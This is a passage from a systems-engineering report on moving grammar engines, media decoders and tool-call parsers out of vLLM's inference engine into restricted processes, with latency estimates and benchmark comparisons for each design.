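This design also works poorly with newer libraries. LLGuidance and XGrammar-2 do part of their compiling during generation, so the restricted process would have to either pass on an unfinished grammar or finish compiling first, which would lose the faster start. The code that tracks a reply's position in the grammar would stay in the engine. That code includes the function behind XGrammar's 2025 recursion flaw, so moving only the compiler might not have prevented the crash.

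Caching also makes grammar engines harder to move. Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools picked at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but about 80% of the parts were reusable. Starting a fresh compiler process for each request, as an operator might when parsing images, would lose that reuse. If customers shared a compiler, a customer who took it over could plant a false grammar that changed another customer's answers. A separate cache for each customer is a reasonable compromise.

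### Masking in a separate process too

The restricted process could also compute the masks. LLGuidance's documentation describes the library's work as a loop of computing a mask, using it to pick a token, and reporting that token to the parser. In this design, the restricted process would send a mask of about 16 kilobytes for each sequence, and the engine would reply with a token ID of a few bytes.

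A mask is much easier to check than a compiled grammar. With a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, the engine would check that it had received exactly 4,008 integers for each sequence. It can safely apply any mask that allows at least one token, and should end the request if the mask allows none. A hijacked process could send a mask that allows the wrong tokens, but this would only spoil the format of the answer. It couldn't make the engine read outside a buffer.

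Timing looks manageable for most models. In the earlier example, 256 masks take 1.6 milliseconds to compute and 0.4 milliseconds to copy, so they would be ready well before a 10-millisecond step ended. A small model leaves less time. Li and colleagues measured 599 tokens per second for a 0.6-billion-parameter model handling one request, or about 1.7 milliseconds per token, so even a short delay between the processes could slow it down.

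Keeping the two processes in sync is harder. If the restricted process misses a token, every later mask for that reply may be wrong. Speculative decoding makes this more difficult because the grammar has to move forward through the drafted tokens and then back again. vLLM also has to detect when the model has finished reasoning, since it may enforce the schema only after that point. vLLM's image caches went out of sync in a simpler exchange. Numbering the steps would let the engine detect a mask meant for a different position.

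The engine would also need a rule for masks that arrive late. If it waited, one customer's schema could delay the whole batch, and if it continued without the mask, the answer might break the schema. The safest choice is to leave the late request out of the next step and end it after repeated delays. This would require a substantial change to vLLM's scheduler, because vLLM now prepares the masks for a batch together.

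### Keeping both stages in the engine

The third option is to leave the grammar engine where it is, limit its time and memory, and confine each error to the request that caused it. This takes the least work and would have prevented most of the failures above, including all three in the 2026 advisory. vLLM's developers have mostly followed this approach.

Error handling inside the engine's process can't contain a segmentation fault, because the operating system kills the whole process before the engine can return an error to the customer. Time limits are also less reliable within a process, because a program can stop waiting for a thread but usually can't safely stop one that is busy in C++ code. On a 16-core server, vLLM's pool has eight compiling threads, so eight patterns that never finished compiling could occupy them all even after the customers had received error messages. Compiling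 in a separate process avoids this problem because the operating system can kill that process at any time.

A suitable time limit is also hard to choose. Li and colleagues built grammars that switch format when one of 100 randomly named tags appears. Compiling one took 15.5 seconds in standard notation and 2 seconds in their own. A one-second limit would reject legitimate requests like these, while a 20-second limit would let an attacker use a lot of processor time per request.

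The table compares how well the three designs contain a failure, meaning that other customers' requests continue.

| Failure | Compile separately | Compile and mask separately | Keep both in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that takes exponential time | Contained | Contained | Only if the limit stops the work |
| Cache that fills memory | Contained | Contained | Needs a size limit |
| Error from an invalid schema | Contained | Contained | Contained if the engine catches it |
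| Endless recursion during generation | Not contained | Contained | Not contained |
| Memory corruption in the library | Only while compiling | Contained | Not contained |

Moving both stages out of the engine gives the strongest protection, and the measurements suggest that most services could tolerate the overhead. Moving only the compiler is harder to justify, because the engine must then parse a complicated new format and still runs some of the risky code.

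Until a server offers the full split, an operator can reduce the risk by setting vLLM's grammar library to LLGuidance, which replaces most of the C++ with Rust. Deep recursion can still crash a Rust program. OpenAI had switched its own structured outputs to LLGuidance by May 2025, according to the library's developers. Operators should test the change with their own models first, because Li and colleagues found that LLGuidance 1.2.0 in SGLang gave empty answers with one model and made another drift from English into other languages.

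On a one-GPU vLLM server, using the multi-process executor also makes an attack harder, although the engine core can still send commands to the worker. A service that doesn't need customers' own schemas can avoid most of the risk by having its proxy reject them and offering a short list of schemas the operator has tested.

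## What a process boundary costs in latency

Moving a parser into another process on the same machine should add well under a millisecond for text, about 1.5 milliseconds for a photo and about 9 milliseconds for 32 frames of video. Customers usually wait much longer than that for the first token. The delay becomes a problem if requests have to queue for the parser, if the server starts a new Python program for each request, or if the parser has to reread a long conversation for every token of the reply.

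### Waking, serializing and copying

When the parser runs in a separate process, the server has to wake that process each time it sends work. This normally takes tens of microseconds through a local socket. The estimates below assume 50 microseconds each way, or 0.1 milliseconds for a round trip. Waking the process can take much longer on a busy machine, because there may be no free processor core to run it.

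The sender also has to serialize the data, or turn it into a sequence of bytes. This takes little time for text, as the SMG tests in PyTorch's post showed with one request at a time, but it can take longer for images. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has about 3.1 million colour values. Written as decimal numbers in JSON, they would take up about 30 megabytes, and reading them back could take longer than decoding the original photo. This is another reason for a parser to return raw pixels.

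Copying time depends on the size of the data. The table assumes the machine copies data in memory at 10 gigabytes per second. The network speed of 20 gigabits per second is the peak measured in NVIDIA's *When to Use Encode-Prefill-Decode Disaggregation to Accelerate Multimodal Model Serving*.

| Payload | Size | One copy in memory | One transfer over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 token IDs, four bytes each | 40 KB | 0.004 ms | 0.016 ms |
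| One 1,024 by 1,024 image, three 32-bit values per pixel | 12.6 MB | 1.3 ms | 5 ms |
| 32 video frames of 1,280 by 720, three bytes per pixel | 88 MB | 9 ms | 35 ms |

Storing each colour value in 32 bits instead of one byte makes the data four times larger and the copy take four times as long. With one byte per colour, the image shrinks to 3.1 megabytes and takes 0.3 milliseconds to copy. With 32-bit values, the video grows to 354 megabytes and takes 35 milliseconds. The decoder should therefore return bytes and let the receiving side convert them to 32-bit values, which requires only simple arithmetic.

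A socket usually copies data twice, once into the kernel and once out of it. Shared memory avoids both copies, but if the parser is untrusted, the receiver still has to copy the data before checking it. On servers with two processors, copying is also slower when one processor uses memory attached to the other. For this reason, vLLM can tie each GPU worker to the processor nearest its GPU.

Decoding takes longer than copying. A one-megapixel JPEG takes very roughly 10 milliseconds to decode on one processor core. The 32 video frames would take about 100 milliseconds, assuming 3 milliseconds per frame. In both cases, copying the data once adds about a tenth to the decoding time.

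The copy is an even smaller share of the whole wait for a reply. Ben Shabat (2026), in *How I massively improved my AI inference performance without buying new hardware*, cut the time to first token on H200 GPUs from 995 to 287 milliseconds by routing requests better, which saved more than 500 times as long as it takes to copy the image. llm-d (2026), an open-source project for running inference across many machines, tested requests with media on 16 H200s. At 5 to 40 requests per second, 90% of requests got their first token in under a second. An operator who meets a one-second target could add a 1.5-millisecond boundary for photos without noticing.

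### Sandboxes and start-up

None of the serving benchmarks in this section ran a parser in a sandbox, so the figures here are estimates.

A system-call filter adds roughly a tenth of a microsecond to each call, so a decoder that makes 1,000 calls would take about 0.1 milliseconds longer. The filter doesn't slow down the arithmetic, which is most of a decoder's work.

gVisor adds more to each call. At an assumed 2 extra microseconds, the same decoder would lose 2 milliseconds. A program that opens many small files would suffer more, but a decoder that reads one file from a pipe makes few calls.

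A small virtual machine runs arithmetic at nearly full speed because the processor executes the guest's instructions directly. But data has to pass through a simulated device, which usually means extra copies. Starting the machine causes a larger delay. Firecracker's specification allows up to 125 milliseconds before the guest's first program runs.

Start-up time matters because the safest design starts a new process for each request. A small compiled program starts in about a millisecond. Python with an image library may take 100 milliseconds or more, and a full inference server takes far longer. In September 2026 the vLLM project reported that shipping its Python code in precompiled form saved about 18 seconds per start on H100 servers, even with the model already on the machine. A parser process should therefore load only the decoder and none of vLLM.

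Starting processes in advance hides this delay from the customer, but the server still has to do the work. At 100 photos per second and 100 milliseconds of processor time per start, ten cores would do nothing except start Python. Starting a compiled decoder that takes one millisecond would use only a tenth of one core. Operators who want a new process for each photo therefore have good reason to avoid Python for the decoder.

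### Waiting under load

A process boundary adds steps to each request, but it can shorten the average wait on a busy server. Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the number of requests the server completes per second. When throughput is too low, requests queue and latency rises.

Suppose a GPU worker spends 20 milliseconds preparing each photo and 80 milliseconds running the model. Moving the preparation to another process adds a 2-millisecond transfer. On an idle server, a request then takes 102 milliseconds instead of 100.

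Now suppose nine requests arrive per second. A standard queueing formula gives the average time in the system, including waiting, as

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the server can complete per second and λ is the number that arrive. The combined worker can complete 10 per second, so the average is 1 / (10 − 9), or one second.

After the split, the preparation process can complete 50 requests per second and the GPU worker 12.5. A request spends an average of 1 / (50 − 9) seconds, or 24 milliseconds, in the first and 1 / (12.5 − 9) seconds, or 286 milliseconds, in the second. Including the hop between them, a request takes about 312 milliseconds, less than a third of the time before the split.

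The formula assumes random arrivals and a server that handles one request at a time, but GPUs process requests in batches. The split also uses an extra processor core. Still, the example shows why slightly reducing the GPU's work can save much more time than the hop adds.

The parser can develop its own queue. If 100 photos arrive per second and each takes 10 milliseconds to decode, a single decoding process would be busy all the time, and random bursts would make its queue grow without limit. Four processes would each be busy only a quarter of the time.

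NVIDIA has published a result that comes close to measuring the effect of moving a media decoder. Dynamo's `--frontend-decoding` option moves media downloading and decoding from the GPU worker to the frontend, which decodes several files in parallel and sends pixels to the worker. In a test that NVIDIA labels "30×256", apparently 30 images of up to 256 tokens each, the average time for an encoding request fell from 281 to 207 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile time fell from 752 to 582 milliseconds.

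NVIDIA built that split for speed and describes no restrictions on the frontend's decoder, so the test can't show how much latency a secure version would add. But if a restricted process added 2 milliseconds per image and handled the images one after another, it would add 60 milliseconds for 30 images and still finish slightly ahead of the original set-up. Handling the images in parallel would add much less.

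### Shared memory in vLLM

vLLM's developers have already had to reduce the delay between their own processes. On a server with several GPUs, an image used to travel from the API server to the engine core and then through sockets to every worker. According to vLLM, these transfers can become a major bottleneck for large inputs.

Cohere, a company that develops language models, contributed a faster method:

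1. The API server writes the image once into a shared block of memory.
2. It sends the image's address to the workers through the ordinary channel.
3. Each worker reads the image at that address.
4. The API server reuses the space only after every worker has finished with it.

Cohere's developers tested this with a vision model on four A100 GPUs.

| Requests | Time to first token before | After | Change |
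|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3,899 ms | 3,491 ms | −10.5% |
| Repeated, with the image and earlier computation cached | 790 ms | 471 ms | −40.5% |

The saving on new requests, about 408 milliseconds, is much larger than copying time alone would explain. Even if each of the four workers received its own copy of 30 megabytes of images, copying the 120 megabytes would take only 12 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second. vLLM attributes the gain to fewer transfers and less queueing between processes. Copying time is therefore only the minimum added latency, and a badly designed channel can add many times more on a busy server with several workers.

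A second test showed no benefit. *Add tensor IPC transfer mechanism for multimodal data* (brandonpelfrey, 2026) proposed sending video from the API server to the engine core through shared memory. On one H100 GPU, with up to 400 requests in progress, the average time to first token was 34.9 seconds without this route and 34.5 seconds with it. The developer ran the test several times and called the results approximately identical.

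With only one GPU, each video crossed a single boundary, which probably explains much of the difference from Cohere's result. But the test couldn't have detected a delay of a few milliseconds, since requests spent most of those 35 seconds waiting. In the published run, the typical time for each token after the first also rose from 26 to 75 milliseconds, which is a large increase to attribute to random variation.

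Sharing memory takes some work even when nothing is copied. Modal, a cloud company, found that SGLang did bookkeeping every time it opened shared GPU memory. Saving the result for reuse cut the average time to first token from 965 to 838 milliseconds and raised throughput by 16%.

A server can save time by skipping unnecessary transfers. vLLM's release notes for *v0.29.0* describe a change that stops the server from sending image arrays to the workers when saved computation already covers them. The same release fixed a bug in which repeated requests with media could shut down the engine if the shared-memory cache was on.

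Cohere's design lets workers read the API server's memory directly. Adding a security boundary would require an extra copy, which would take about a millisecond for a 9-megabyte image, a small fraction of the 408 milliseconds saved.

### Separate encoders

Engineers have measured the effects of separating vision encoders more thoroughly than the effects of separating media decoders. An encoder is not a parser, but these measurements show how much a boundary around image processing can affect latency.

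| Test | Time to first token, together | Time to first token, separate | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, text requests in mixed traffic | 92 ms | 53 ms | Same GPUs |
| NVIDIA, image requests in mixed traffic | 290 ms | 201 ms | Same GPUs |
| vLLM, slowest 1% of requests, short prompts | Not given | Often 20–50% lower | Same number of GPUs |
| SGLang, one request per second, about four images each | Not given | 6–8 times lower | Five or six GPUs instead of four |
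| llm-d, a Kimi vision model under load | 10–12 s | 3–4 s | Four added encoder devices |

NVIDIA's comparison is the most useful here because the encoders and the language model ran in separate processes on the same GPUs. Text requests benefited most because they no longer had to wait for the encoder. The frontend decoded media throughout NVIDIA's tests, so the gain came only from moving the encoder.

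The two largest improvements are harder to interpret because some of the gain would have come from any extra hardware. LMSYS compared four GPUs with five or six, and the configuration in llm-d's *Scaling Vision Heavy Kimi VL with Heterogeneous EPD* had four more devices than the original. The vLLM comparison used equal hardware, but its 20-second limit for the first token was very generous.

Running the encoder separately from the language model made some requests slower. According to LMSYS, sending embeddings between machines can take longer than the split saves when requests have few images. In NVIDIA's tests of requests with five images, running the encoders in separate processes on the same GPUs cut the total time by 11.8% for replies of 128 tokens. It increased the total time by 2.5% for replies of 2,048 tokens, because the encoders competed with the language model for the GPUs.

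A split can also repeat work. Dynamo can process the prompt on one worker and generate the reply on another, and according to NVIDIA's guide, the second worker then loads video and audio again. Decoding the 32 frames above a second time would add about 100 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as copying the pixels. Loading the media twice also puts a media decoder next to the weights on both workers.

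### Output, one token at a time

Although a photo crosses the process boundary only once, each token of the reply crosses it separately. In an ordinary vLLM server this adds very little latency, because the GPU doesn't wait for the API server to handle one token before it computes the next. If each message takes 0.05 milliseconds, each token of a 1,000-token reply arrives 0.05 milliseconds later, so the whole reply finishes only 0.05 milliseconds later.

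The delay adds up only when the inference engine has to wait for an answer before continuing. A 0.1-millisecond round trip before each of 1,000 tokens would lengthen the reply by 100 milliseconds. Grammar engines mostly avoid this delay by computing masks while the GPU is busy.

vLLM's derender service has a different problem when it streams replies. Because it keeps no state, the program that coordinates the request has to send everything the service needs with each chunk of output. A chunk is normally one token. Without a tool-call or reasoning parser, the service needs only a small, fixed amount of history. With a parser, it needs the whole prompt and all the output so far.

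Suppose the prompt has 100,000 tokens and the reply has 1,000. In JSON, a token ID with its comma takes about six bytes, and ordinary English text has about four bytes per token.

| Sent with each chunk | Size per chunk | Over 1,000 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt token IDs | 600 KB | 600 MB |
| Original chat request | 400 KB | 400 MB |
| Output so far, with the length of each earlier chunk | 4 KB on average | 4 MB in each direction |

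The total is about one gigabyte for a reply with roughly 4 kilobytes of text. By vLLM's estimate, prompt token IDs make up about 99% of each request in this example. The estimate seems to leave out the original chat request, which the caller must also resend and which contains the same prompt as text.

One such reply is manageable. Each chunk takes about 0.4 milliseconds to send at 20 gigabits per second, plus about 2 milliseconds to read if the service parses JSON at an assumed 500 megabytes per second. But 100 customers who each receive 50 tokens per second would generate 5 gigabytes of traffic per second, which is twice what that network can carry. Reading that traffic would occupy ten processor cores.

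Parsing can take even longer. The service can't save a parser's state and send it back to the caller, so it builds a new parser for every chunk and feeds it all the earlier chunks in order. For a reply of *n* tokens, this takes about *n*²/2 parser calls, or 500,000 for 1,000 tokens.

Some parsers also reread all the text so far at each call. vLLM gives its parsers for Hermes tool calls and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning as examples. When the third token arrives, such a parser reads one token, then two, then three, for a total of six. Adding this up for every chunk gives

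*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) / 6

which is about 167 million token readings for a 1,000-token reply. The work grows with the cube of the length, so a reply ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much. The service also scans the full prompt once per chunk, which adds another 100 million token readings here. By default, it does all this replaying on a single worker thread, so several long replies would have to wait for each other.

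If the service kept the parser in memory between chunks, the caller could send the prompt once, then send only the new token and a reply identifier with each chunk. At about 100 bytes per chunk, the 1,000 chunks would total 100 kilobytes. A parser that starts from the beginning at each chunk would process about 500,000 tokens over the whole reply, while one that saves its position would process 1,000.

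If the service keeps state, every chunk of a reply has to reach the same server, a crash loses the reply's history, and the service has to delete parsers that callers abandon. These are ordinary problems, and the usual vLLM API server already keeps its parsers in memory. vLLM calls the current derender method a deliberately minimal first version.

Keeping state also works well with a security boundary. An operator could give each reply its own restricted parser process, which would hold that reply's state and exit when the reply ended. Until vLLM offers something like this, a service with long prompts can request complete replies instead of streamed ones. This takes only one call to the derender service, but the customer has to wait for the full answer.

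### Added delay by parser and boundary

The estimates in the table assume that the parser is already running and has no queue. A restricted process uses shared memory, with one copy by the receiver and a system-call filter. gVisor and virtual machines copy the data three times. A separate host uses the 20-gigabit network and adds 0.2 milliseconds per round trip. The measured column gives the change when engineers made a similar split for speed. A dash means none of the benchmarks above isolates that parser.

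| Parser and payload | Restricted process (estimated) | gVisor or small virtual machine (estimated) | Separate host (estimated) | Similar split (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer, 10,000 token IDs | 0.1–0.2 ms | Under 0.5 ms | 0.2 ms | – |
| Image decoder, one 12.6 MB image | 1.5 ms | 4–6 ms | 5 ms | 74 ms faster on NVIDIA's "30×256" test |
| Video decoder, 32 frames, 88 MB | 9 ms | 27–29 ms | 36 ms | – |
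| Grammar engine, masks for 256 replies, per step | 0.5 ms, usually hidden | 1.5 ms, usually hidden | 2 ms, usually hidden | – |
| Tool-call parser that keeps its state, per token | 0.1 ms | Under 0.5 ms | 0.2 ms | – |
| Tool-call parser in vLLM's streaming derender service, 100,000-token prompt, per token | Over 2 ms, rising | Over 2 ms, rising | Over 2 ms, rising | – |
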